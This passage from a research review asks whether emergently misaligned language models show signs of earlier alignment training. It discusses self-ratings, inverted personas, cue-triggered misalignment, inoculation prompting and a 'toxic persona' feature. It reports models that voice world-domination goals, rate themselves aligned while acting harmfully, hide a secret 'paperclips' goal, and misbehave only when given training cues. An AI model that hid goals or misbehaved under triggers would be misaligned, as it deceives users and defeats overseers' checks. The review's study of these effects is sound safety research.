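Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and e^H is the effective number of positions. If 20 answers split evenly between two positions, the effective number is 2. If 19 agree and one contradicts them, it is about 1.22. Unlike error-incoherence, this number doesn't rise automatically when a model misbehaves less often.

The 16 ordinary chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code had an entropy of 0.89, equivalent to about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. The sorting was fairly reliable. It recovered the correct groups in artificial sets of answers, and a smaller judge model agreed 92% of the time on whether a set contained a contradiction.

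These results show that a drifted model can contradict itself much more than its starting model, but the cause may not be a loss of alignment. The insecure-code model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 94% to 78%, so some of its contradictions may come from general damage. Other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without losing any accuracy. Two of these were trained on economics answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant, which aren't obviously harmful, and mixing ordinary data into their training restored their coherence. This suggests that narrow training can cause contradictions even when it doesn't teach bad conduct. Graham and colleagues didn't test a secure-code control, which would have helped to separate the effect of narrow training from that of lost alignment.

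Adding more reasoning to the insecure-code training answers lowered the model's entropy by 0.27, but the model was still far less consistent than the ordinary chat models. Its inconsistency therefore depends partly on how the training answers are written.

One type of contradiction might be more closely linked to an aligned prior. In some answers, the insecure-code model openly said it wanted power, while in others it excused rule-breaking as a way to make the world better. Graham and colleagues suggest that the starting model's strong dispositions towards harmless behaviour remain active and mix with the new malicious tendencies, producing noble excuses for bad conduct. If a never-aligned model given the same harmful training rarely made such excuses, they would be a useful sign of earlier alignment training. But a pretrained model could also have learned the pattern from fiction, where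 villains often justify themselves, and the researchers did not test any pretrained models.

Pretrained models may well contradict themselves more often than drifted ones. In Giordani's measurements, the pretrained Qwen model spread its next-token predictions more widely than the insecure-code model did. Wider predictions usually produce more varied answers, though the answers may differ only in wording. If pretrained models also vary more in the positions they take, inconsistency between attempts would be slight evidence that a model was never aligned.

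Researchers could help settle this by repeatedly sampling both models in the matched pair proposed for the retraining test before retraining them. Both models would need the same temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so nearly all variation between attempts disappears whatever the model's history.

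## Questionnaires that ask models to describe themselves

Researchers can also ask a model directly what its values are. The answers are easy to collect, but they may be no more reliable than the rest of the model's output. For example, the insecure-code model that Graham and colleagues sampled produced contradictory statements about its identity.

Self-description could reveal a system's history only if drifted models described themselves differently from never-aligned models that behave equally badly. Two studies from 2026 measured how drifted models describe themselves. There is less evidence on pretrained models, and most of it comes from different questions.

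### Self-ratings after harmful training and retraining

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or the 6,000 insecure-code tasks. They then retrained each model on the same questions or tasks with correct answers or secure code. At every stage, they gave the model 320 provocative prompts and scored the worst of its ten answers to each. They also asked it to rate itself on six scales, such as good to evil and harmless to harmful, without showing it any examples of its behaviour.

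The self-ratings used four formats. In one, the model chose between two words, such as "harmless" and "harmful". In another, it placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10. In a third, it rated from 1 to 5 how well a statement such as "I am honest rather than dishonest" described it. In the fourth, which was indirect, the prompt stated that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents always answer in German, then asked an unrelated question, and the language of the reply counted as the rating. Vaugrante and colleagues converted all the results to a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned) and averaged them.

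The average self-rating was 0.04 for the starting models, 0.53 after harmful fine-tuning and 0.19 after retraining. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. Some self-ratings were still far from the measured harmfulness.

| Model and harmful data | Harm before retraining | Harm after retraining | Self-rating before retraining | Self-rating after retraining |
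|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Retraining worked well on the full-sized GPT-4.1, and its self-ratings improved to match. On the smallest trivia model, nano, retraining lowered harm by only 18% but the self-rating by 78%. An auditor relying on the questionnaire would have concluded that this model had largely recovered. Much of the 0.79 correlation comes from the large differences between training stages. Among the six retrained models alone, the rank correlation calculated from the published averages is only about 0.4.

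The scoring also makes the middle of the scale hard to interpret. A model that answered at random would score about 0.5, because Vaugrante and colleagues balanced the order of the options and scored ambiguous answers as 0.5. The trivia models averaged 0.67, which random answers can't explain. The insecure-code models averaged 0.38, the same score a model would get if it answered like the starting model a quarter of the time and at random otherwise. This is plausible, since Vaugrante and colleagues report that the code models often gave random or irrelevant output. But the full-sized code model rated itself 0.66 on the scale from good to evil, so noise probably doesn't account for the whole shift.

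A pretrained model that answered at random would score about 0.5, close to the drifted models' average. The study tested no pretrained models, so a rating in this range can't show whether a system was ever aligned.

### Harmful models that identify as aligned

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that whether a model's self-description matches its conduct depends on the harmful data used to fine-tune it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets, one of insecure code and five of bad advice about finance, medicine, extreme sports, security and law. They then showed each model descriptions of two AI systems and asked which it more closely resembled. For example, one description might be of a cautious assistant that challenges stereotypes, and the other of a system that considers gender equality unnecessary.

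The models trained on financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although they also behaved badly. When each model was given 350 test questions ten times, the security model gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of them, the legal model to 92%, the insecure-code model to 65%, and the other three models to between 87% and 93%. Weckauff and colleagues call a model a coherent persona if its self-description matches its harmful conduct, and an inverted persona if it behaves harmfully but identifies as aligned.

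The source of the data might explain this split better than the subject of the advice, since bad legal and financial advice seem to be similar kinds of harm. One earlier research team had created the financial, medical and sports datasets, while the other three came from two papers that Evans co-wrote. The tone or format of the examples could therefore matter more than their subject. The same split appeared less sharply in Llama 3.1 70B, where the financial, sports and medical models chose the misaligned description 76% to 95% of the time and the other three chose the aligned one 86% to 99% of the time. This suggests that the split isn't peculiar to Qwen, but the Llama experiment used the same six datasets, so it can't separate the effect of their subjects from that of their sources.

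The results also depend on the form of the question. On the four-format questionnaire, the inverted-persona Qwen models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on the scale from aligned to misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the starting model. The questionnaire therefore detected some change in these models, even though they always identified with the aligned system when choosing between two descriptions.

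In another test, the researchers paired each model's actual answer to a question with a substitute, which was harmless if the actual answer was harmful and vice versa. They then asked the model which one it would be more likely to produce. The financial model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its own very harmful ones only 14% of the time.

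Weckauff and colleagues call this test output recognition, but it may not measure recognition. The insecure-code model rejected 86% of its very harmful answers in favour of harmless substitutes, so it preferred the harmless text in nearly every pair, whoever had written it. A model could get these scores without being able to recognise its own writing, by picking the answer that best fitted the character it was describing. The result still supports the split between the two groups, because it comes from a different task, but it adds no evidence that the models have access to facts about themselves.

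Self-ratings can also change without a change in conduct. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious before they trained it on the financial, medical or sports advice. The extra training raised the model's self-rated misalignment but barely changed its share of harmful answers. Earlier training can therefore leave a trace in what a model says about itself, but in this experiment the trace came from claims about consciousness rather than from lost alignment.

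### Separate directions for harm and self-description

A preliminary analysis of the Qwen models' activations suggests that harmful conduct and self-description are partly separate inside the network. For each model, Weckauff and colleagues subtracted the average activations during harmless answers from those during harmful ones. They also subtracted the average activations during aligned self-ratings from those during misaligned ones. Each subtraction gave a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was close to 0 in every model.

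They suggest this could explain how a model can behave badly while describing itself as aligned. But the two directions were also nearly perpendicular in the coherent-persona models, whose conduct and self-descriptions matched, so the result can't explain why the two groups differ. It is also less surprising than it sounds, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

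The directions also came from different tasks. In one, the model answered provocative questions, while in the other it rated itself, often with a single word or digit. The researchers averaged activations over the tokens of the model's answer, so the self-rating direction may partly reflect which word or digit the model had just written. Measuring both directions within the same kind of answer would be a fairer comparison. The analysis also included no pretrained model, so it doesn't show whether alignment training contributed to the separation.

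### What pretrained models say about themselves

A pretrained model may not answer a question, so researchers can instead give it the start of a sentence to complete. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses openings such as "My purpose is to" and "I would describe myself as", then has a judge classify the completions by the role they suggest, such as therapist or life coach. This measures which speaker the model predicts for the text, and that speaker may not be an AI.

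When the older Pythia models write "I", the word almost never refers to the model. Šekrst prompted a Pythia model with 410 million parameters with questions and statements about inner life and collected 42,500 continuations. Only 62 contained a first-person claim to be an AI, and all were accidental. Given the question "Are you conscious?", the model might produce a reply from someone discussing meditation or from a person in an interview.

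OLMo 2, which had assistant transcripts in its pretraining data, produced some first-person claims to be an AI. But 74% of these claims came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot, and only 0.8% of its replies in a plain question-and-answer format contained one. It was far more likely to write about AI in the third person. Šekrst concludes that the pretrained model had learned to depict machines that talk about themselves, but not to speak as one.

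After post-training, OLMo 2 referred to itself in the first person as an AI in 33.8% of its continuations, up from 1.8%, although part of the increase comes from the dialogue formatting that only the post-trained versions received. In the plain format, the pretrained model denied having an inner life in 41% of its replies and claimed one in 30%. The finished assistant denied having one in 59% and claimed one in 8%.

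The training text helps explain the difference. The phrase "as an AI language model" does not appear in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's pretraining data. It appears about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 2,700 times per billion in the dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2. A system that often uses this phrase has probably trained on assistant dialogues. The phrase is evidence of the role the system learned, not of its values, because a helpful-only model could use it too.

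Claims about consciousness are less useful, because developers can push them in either direction. According to Šekrst, a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback more strongly endorsed claims that they were conscious than models trained without it. Post-training had the opposite effect in OLMo 2.

Šekrst also describes a newer study in which Plisiecki and colleagues gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models, many of them pretrained. They allowed the pretrained models to reply only with numbers from the rating scale. This ensures that every item gets an answer, but it hides whether a model would otherwise have answered as a person, a chatbot or nobody in particular.

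All of these questions concern identity or inner life. The closest comparison on alignment comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, which tested models with 6.9 billion parameters before any post-training. The prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation such as designing its own successor, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. A model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered the rate to 31%, and instead adding about 1% of synthetic text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

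These are choices of action rather than self-descriptions, but Vaugrante and colleagues gave their models a similar test of intentions. The GPT-4.1 starting models chose the misaligned option 2% of the time, the insecure-code models 23% and the wrong-trivia models 90%. The 31% and 45% from the two pretrained models without the added text would fall between the two kinds of drifted model. The questions and models differ too much for a precise comparison, and 45% is close to the 50% that random choices would produce. Still, the figures give no reason to expect a single cut-off to separate drifted models from pretrained ones.

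### A secret goal from fiction

A model may also claim to have a goal that its training never gave it. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". It then reasoned about how to keep this goal hidden, and gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer.

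An AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded this goal. They think the network had learned that the Assistant is an AI and generated a plausible secret for it based on the AI characters in its pretraining data. They add that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a wish to take over the world to make paperclips, which is consistent with the goal coming from pretraining.

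The prompt had already established that there was a secret goal, so the model only had to supply one. The completion is therefore little evidence either way about whether Claude had a hidden goal. It does show that a model can state a goal, and even a plan to conceal it, because the preceding text makes such a statement likely.

The same caution applies to drifted models. Vaugrante and colleagues asked the models trained on wrong trivia answers what they would do without supervision, and got answers such as "World Domination" and "To conquer the digital universe". These answers could come from the same fiction about AI. A pretrained model was trained on those stories too, and might well give the same answers if a prompt presented it as an AI with no one watching. A villainous self-description is therefore weak evidence that a model was once aligned, and weak evidence of what it would actually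 do.

### Memory and imitation

The inverted-persona models are the best candidates for models that "remember" aligned values, because they still identify with the aligned system even though they no longer reliably act on those values. Harmful fine-tuning may have changed how the Assistant behaves without changing what post-training taught the model to say about it. In that case, the self-description would be left over from the model's earlier alignment.

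The drifted model could also be imitating its training text when it chooses the aligned description. Product pages and chat transcripts often present AI assistants as safe and helpful, so a pretrained model could learn to describe an AI that way. To test this, researchers could fine-tune pretrained Qwen on the same security advice and offer it the same two descriptions. If it also chose the aligned one every time, researchers could learn nothing about earlier alignment from the drifted model's choice. If it chose the misaligned one, or chose at random, the drifted model's answer would look more like a remnant of earlier alignment.

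Šekrst proposes two conditions for treating a self-report as evidence of what it describes. The word "I" must refer to the system that produces the report, and the state described must help cause the report. If the second condition holds, changing the state while keeping the prompt the same should change the report. The experiment on GPT-4.1 comes close to testing this, because the models gave different answers to the same questions as their conduct changed. However, the fine-tuning data could have changed conduct and self-description separately, and in the nano trivia model one recovered without the other.

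This test is stricter for a model's report about its own history, because past alignment training would have to change what the model says even when its present behavior is the same. A language model has no record of its training to consult, only the weights that training changed. If it says it used to be harmless, it may be reflecting those changes or continuing a familiar story about a good machine that went wrong. Neither of the two studies of drifted models compared models that behaved equally badly but had different training histories.

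Researchers can train models to report drift more directly. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models and measured how fine-tuning had changed each one's safety. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes a fine-tuned model state whether it has become safer or riskier in areas such as violence and cybercrime. The adapter also worked on fine-tuned models and risk areas that were not in its training data.

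This could help a developer check a model for side effects of fine-tuning, but it would help much less with a system of unknown origin. The best-performing version of the adapter processes the starting model's contribution and the changes from fine-tuning separately, so it needs both. Anyone who has both already knows which model the system came from. Yoshida and colleagues also trained the adapter to describe a change in safety, not to decide whether the starting model had been aligned.

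A language model's refusal to describe itself may be evidence of its history, because the model could have answered, whereas an agent without language, such as the maze mouse, would be silent whatever its history. Vaugrante and colleagues excluded replies such as "I'm an AI language model and don't have a scale rating" from their numerical scores. That was reasonable for measuring self-rated harm, but the wording closely resembles phrases that Šekrst traced to post-training dialogues, so the excluded replies may be better evidence of the models' history than the ratings.

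## Tests that change the role, format or context

In the questionnaires in the previous section, models answered as themselves. Researchers can also ask a model to answer as a tour guide, or to put its answer inside a line of code, and measure how much its behavior changes. The persona theory predicts large changes, so a drifted model's responses to these tests might show that it was once aligned. Researchers have run such tests on many drifted models but on hardly any that were never aligned.

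### A hundred characters and thirty moral questions

Costa and Vicente gave a moral questionnaire to the same GPT and Qwen models whose text coherence they measured, comparing each aligned starting model with its insecure-code and secure-code versions. The prompt told the model to play one of 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. The model then rated 30 items from 0 to 5, including the statement that all children need to learn respect for authority. Each version rated every item ten times as each character, giving about 30,000 ratings per version.

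Two measures summarise the ratings:

susceptibility = average, over the questions, of the standard deviation between the characters' mean ratings

robustness = 1 ÷ average standard deviation of one character's repeated ratings of one question

Susceptibility measures how much the answers differ from one character to another. If a priest's ratings of a statement average 4 and a comedian's average 2, the standard deviation for that question is 1. Robustness measures how consistently each character answers when asked the same question repeatedly. If a character's repeated ratings typically vary by 0.25 points, robustness is 4, and if they vary by a whole point, it is 1.

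After training on insecure code, susceptibility rose by 70% on average across the four models and robustness fell by 75%. But robustness also fell by 60% in the controls trained on secure code. For a single model, a 75% fall would mean that repeated ratings varied four times as much as before, and a 60% fall would mean that they varied 2.5 times as much. Training on harmless code therefore accounts for much of the lost repeatability, so low robustness may be a better sign of narrow fine-tuning than of lost values.

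Fine-tuning on harmful data made the ratings more extreme, with more answers of 0 and 5. This alone can widen the gap between characters, so the rise in susceptibility doesn't mean that the models played their characters with more subtlety. If half the characters used to answer 1 and the other half 4, the standard deviation was 1.5. If they now answer 0 and 5, it is 2.5, although each character is still on the same side of the scale.

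The fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which Costa and Vicente left out of their main analysis, responded differently. Its robustness fell by about 35% after training on either dataset, but its susceptibility hardly changed. Three-quarters of the insecure version's ratings were 5, the top rating, which left little room for ratings to differ between characters. A low susceptibility score can therefore mean either that a model ignores its role or that it gives nearly everything the top rating.

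General damage probably doesn't explain all of these changes. Costa and Vicente also tested general knowledge and simple instruction-following, and interpret the results as evidence against a uniform loss of ability. GPT-4o's robustness dropped even though its open-ended answers still made sense. The researchers found similar changes with other harmful datasets and another questionnaire, but every model they tested had been through post-training.

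### Collapsed characters or a villain

A model trained on answers in which a helpful assistant does harm could learn that this assistant is a villain, while still keeping its characters distinct. Or its internal representations of "assistant", "helpful" and harmful behaviour could merge, leaving it less able to tell characters apart and stay in one role. Costa and Vicente call this second explanation persona-model collapse. They think both may happen, but that the extreme and unstable ratings point to collapse.

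They looked for this loss inside Qwen3 by recording its activations as it responded to the different character prompts. They then calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the differences between characters occupy:

participation ratio = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² ÷ (v₁² + v₂² + …)

Here each v is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If two directions each have a variance of 1, the ratio is 4 ÷ 2, or 2. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, it is 4 ÷ 3.62, or about 1.1, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy wouldn't change the ratio, so such a shift can't cause it to fall.

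In the network's final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the starting model. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the secure-code control's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point. The effect is clearest just before the network picks its next token, so it may partly reflect the more uniform ratings the model was about to give. The analysis covers only one model family, and resampling the characters doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

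Costa and Vicente tested the villain explanation by having the original GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 rate moral concerns while playing eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a corrupt gang enforcer. They compared these ratings with those the insecure-code models gave without a role. The models playing villains gave low ratings to care and fairness, even when they gave the highest ratings to loyalty, authority or purity. The insecure-code models still rated care and fairness highly, while their ratings of other moral concerns rose.

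Toxic role-play doesn't reproduce the pattern. Under the collapse hypothesis, this is because a villain has distinct priorities, whereas the insecure-code model has begun to lose the distinctions between moral concerns. The mismatch counts against those eight villains as an explanation, but other characters might fit better, such as a villain who pretends to be good and so also claims to value care and fairness. A tendency to give high ratings could also produce much the same pattern. The comparison covered only these moral profiles, so it doesn't show whether playing a villain would also lower a model's robustness.

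Li and colleagues also found a link between malice and closeness to the training data in their fine-tuned models, but found none when they prompted a model to act as an evil character. They take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil persona. It is weaker evidence against a persona that appears only in some contexts, because an instruction to be evil applies to the whole conversation, while training examples also tie bad conduct to a particular kind of request.

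### Questions that resemble the training data

The effect of a question's resemblance to the training prompts appears most clearly when only the format changes. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned and had it generate 14,927 number sequences, many containing numbers with grim associations. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned ordinary GPT-4o on the sequences. They asked the resulting "evil numbers" models the eight usual open-ended questions in three ways: unchanged, with a constraint on the form of the answer added at the end, and with text added at both ends so that the question closely resembled a training prompt.

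The question format closest to the training data produced the most misaligned answers. Models trained on numbers that GPT-4o had generated without an instruction, or when told to be helpful, had misalignment rates at or near zero in all three formats, so the unusual wording alone didn't cause the misaligned answers. Asking the GPT-4o models trained on insecure code to answer in Python format or in JSON, a structured data format, raised their misalignment rate.

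The format of the training examples also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as advice or code. In the code version of a dataset on odd tastes, for instance, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns a phrase about out-of-tune recorder solos. The code versions produced less misalignment than the advice versions, by an average of 52.5%. Most test questions ask for opinions or advice, so they are closer in form to the advice data.

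A misalignment rate therefore describes a model under a particular format. Costa and Vicente cite a 2025 research note by Wyse and colleagues whose title describes emergent misalignment as prompt sensitivity. An auditor could miss drift in a model that scores well on ordinary questions only because they look nothing like its harmful training data.

### Harm that appears only with a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Conditional misalignment*. The title refers to misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a bored user mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

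They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In another experiment, they trained models first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The cue for these models was a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to write every answer as a Python string.

| Fine-tuning | Model | Misaligned on ordinary questions | Misaligned with the cue |
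|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.41% |

The mixed data provide strong evidence that models can score well on ordinary questions and still be broadly misaligned. Even when only a tenth of the examples were helpful conversations, the misalignment score on ordinary questions was close to zero. When cued, the models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views as well as writing bad code, as the original insecure-code models did.

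The evidence from later retraining is much weaker. The cued misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions. With 100 answers per question from each of three training runs, a rate of 0.41% would be only about ten of 2,400 answers. Some effect of the harmful training survived 10,000 good examples, since the original GPT-4o scored 0% with the same cue, but the retraining removed most of it. The quick recovery that Wang and colleagues reported after 120 examples should be checked the same way, because far less good training might leave more of the effect behind.

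Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined one of the original controls, models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for. When the prompt imitated the educational requests in their training data, the GPT-4.1 versions gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the secure-code models stayed near zero. The rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o. Explicit requests for insecure code in the training data therefore make the harm spread less, but don't always confine it to code.

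Neither the persona theory nor the theory of learned goals clearly predicts these results. A coding template might work as a cue about who is speaking if the model associates it with a malicious programmer. But a request for a Python string doesn't give a system with a learned goal a new opportunity to pursue it or a lapse in supervision to exploit. A simpler explanation is that the model associates bad conduct with surface features of its training prompts, whether or not a persona is involved.

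### Inoculation prompting

Developers can use this dependence on context to limit what a model learns. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics answers written in Spanish and capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, but often still in capitals.

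The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The fine-tuned models still showed the narrow behaviors they were trained on but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a nearly identical prompt without that detail did not.

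Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction already makes the model more likely to give the bad answers, so training on them changes its general behaviour less. To test this, they first taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to the later training data reduced the spread of Spanish, much as an explicit instruction did. The effect was weaker in a similar test with Alice, a character who writes in capitals.

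A parallel paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), applies the idea to programs written to pass one given test case and fail on other inputs. It recommends choosing the instruction that most reliably produces the bad behaviour before training. This fits the explanation based on surprise, which doesn't involve values. If that explanation is right, inoculation should also work on a pretrained model that can follow the instruction.

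Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You write secure code" could bring back broadly misaligned answers in an inoculated model. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with prompts unrelated to code, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or the secure-code models.

One experiment trained models on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual formatting as those 90 answers. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs, but using the prompt again at test time raised the rate to almost 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected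 characters", also brought the Hitler persona back at a substantial rate. The rates varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

These triggers were weaker when models were trained on their own outputs or when the training answers included written reasoning. GPT-4.1 models that had learned to give false trivia answers gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when the inoculation prompt was repeated if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, although part of that drop also occurred when the reasoning section was left empty.

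Two later methods are meant to narrow the triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait, and gives the clean examples varied prompts, including some that forbid the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a small set of added weights that already produce the unwanted trait. The basic version strongly suppressed that trait but preserved less of the desired trait than inoculation prompting did.

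### What a never-aligned system would show

Strong dependence on context is poor evidence that a system was once aligned. We should expect a pretrained model to change character with its prompt, and Evans and his colleagues report in their poster that renaming the speakers in the training dialogues was enough to remove most of the misalignment in pretrained models. The maze network's goals also depended on its surroundings.

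Persona-model collapse may not be specific to drift either. According to the persona theory, a model learns its characters during pretraining. If harmful fine-tuning damages the mechanism that keeps those characters distinct, it should also do so in a pretrained model that has had no alignment training. The hypothesis would help identify drift only if alignment training made that mechanism more vulnerable, or if the damage looked different in a model with an established Assistant character.

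Conditional misalignment, in which a model behaves well by default and badly only near one kind of task, looks like a more promising sign of earlier alignment, because the model seems to have learned good conduct from somewhere. But it could have learned both behaviours at once. A pretrained model fine-tuned on a mixture of helpful conversations and insecure code might well show the same pattern without ever having been aligned before the harmful training. Good default behaviour may not even require helpful conversations, since the pretrained models on the poster rarely gave misaligned answers after training on secure code.

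The existing test of pretrained Qwen can't settle this, because Betley and colleagues could use only the Flask template, which resembles the training data. They therefore measured the high misalignment rate with a cue present, and nobody knows whether the models would have behaved well on plain questions.

None of these results is therefore known to be specific to drift. The missing control is the role-play test on a pretrained model before and after the same fine-tuning. This would require six versions of one network: the pretrained model and its post-trained counterpart, each before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on secure code, and after fine-tuning on insecure code. The pretrained versions might not follow an instruction to play a tour guide, so the prompt could present the questionnaire as a completed interview with only the rating missing. Researchers could then calculate the average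 and spread of the ratings from the probabilities the network assigns to the digits 0 to 5, which would also stop the fine-tuned models from answering with code.

If robustness fell by similar amounts in the pretrained and post-trained sets, the fall would not show whether a model had been aligned earlier. A much larger fall in the post-trained set would suggest that harmful fine-tuning had removed stability that post-training had created. Even then, an auditor examining an unknown system would see only its present score. If a post-trained model's robustness had dropped from 4 to 1 and a pretrained model had scored 1 from the start, the auditor would get the same score from both.

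## Measurements of internal activations

Two networks can produce similar answers in different ways, so measurements inside the network might distinguish models that score alike on role-play tests.

### Directions, features and steering

For every token a language model processes, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the concept. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations on one kind of text from the average on another, as Giordani did to get his alignment direction.

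This method only finds directions that researchers already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds directions without labels. It learns to rebuild the activations on each token from a small number of features:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature, and a₁ is how active that feature is on the current token. The autoencoder that Wang and colleagues trained has 2.1 million features, but only 64 can be active on any one token. This makes many features specific enough for a person to interpret by reading the passages that activate them most.

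A plausible interpretation doesn't show that a feature affects behaviour. To test that, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction while it writes:

steered activations = activations + α × d

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. If the model's behavior changes accordingly, and steering with random features has no such effect, the feature helps control that behavior.

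### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues suspected that the representations behind emergent misalignment form during pretraining, so they trained their autoencoder on the pretrained version of GPT-4o. They applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and measured how much each feature's average activation on 44 test questions changed. They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the features by average increase.

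Next, they steered ordinary GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of these, they looked for the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. This left ten features, and the one with the largest effect was tenth in the original ranking.

Wang and colleagues named this the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a conversation in which two captured servicemen joke about wartime attacks. In chat data, it activates on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play an unethical character. Its peak activation was higher for a jailbreak of this role-playing type than for a harmless prompt in about 96% of random pairs.

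Strengthening the feature made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, without any harmful fine-tuning. For example, its response to being offered a single wish was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Weakening the feature in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Strengthening it produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, so it doesn't control bad behaviour in general. A feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors, and several of the other ten features also concern sarcasm.

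In a further test, steering ordinary GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it better at predicting the answers in every wrong-advice dataset and worse at predicting those in almost every correct-advice dataset. This suggests that harmful training strengthens the feature because strengthening a character the model already represents is one way to fit the bad examples, as the persona theory proposes.

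The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison, but that test was partly circular because the features had been ranked using nine of the misaligned models. The experiments with mixed data are more informative. The feature rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was 0%. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

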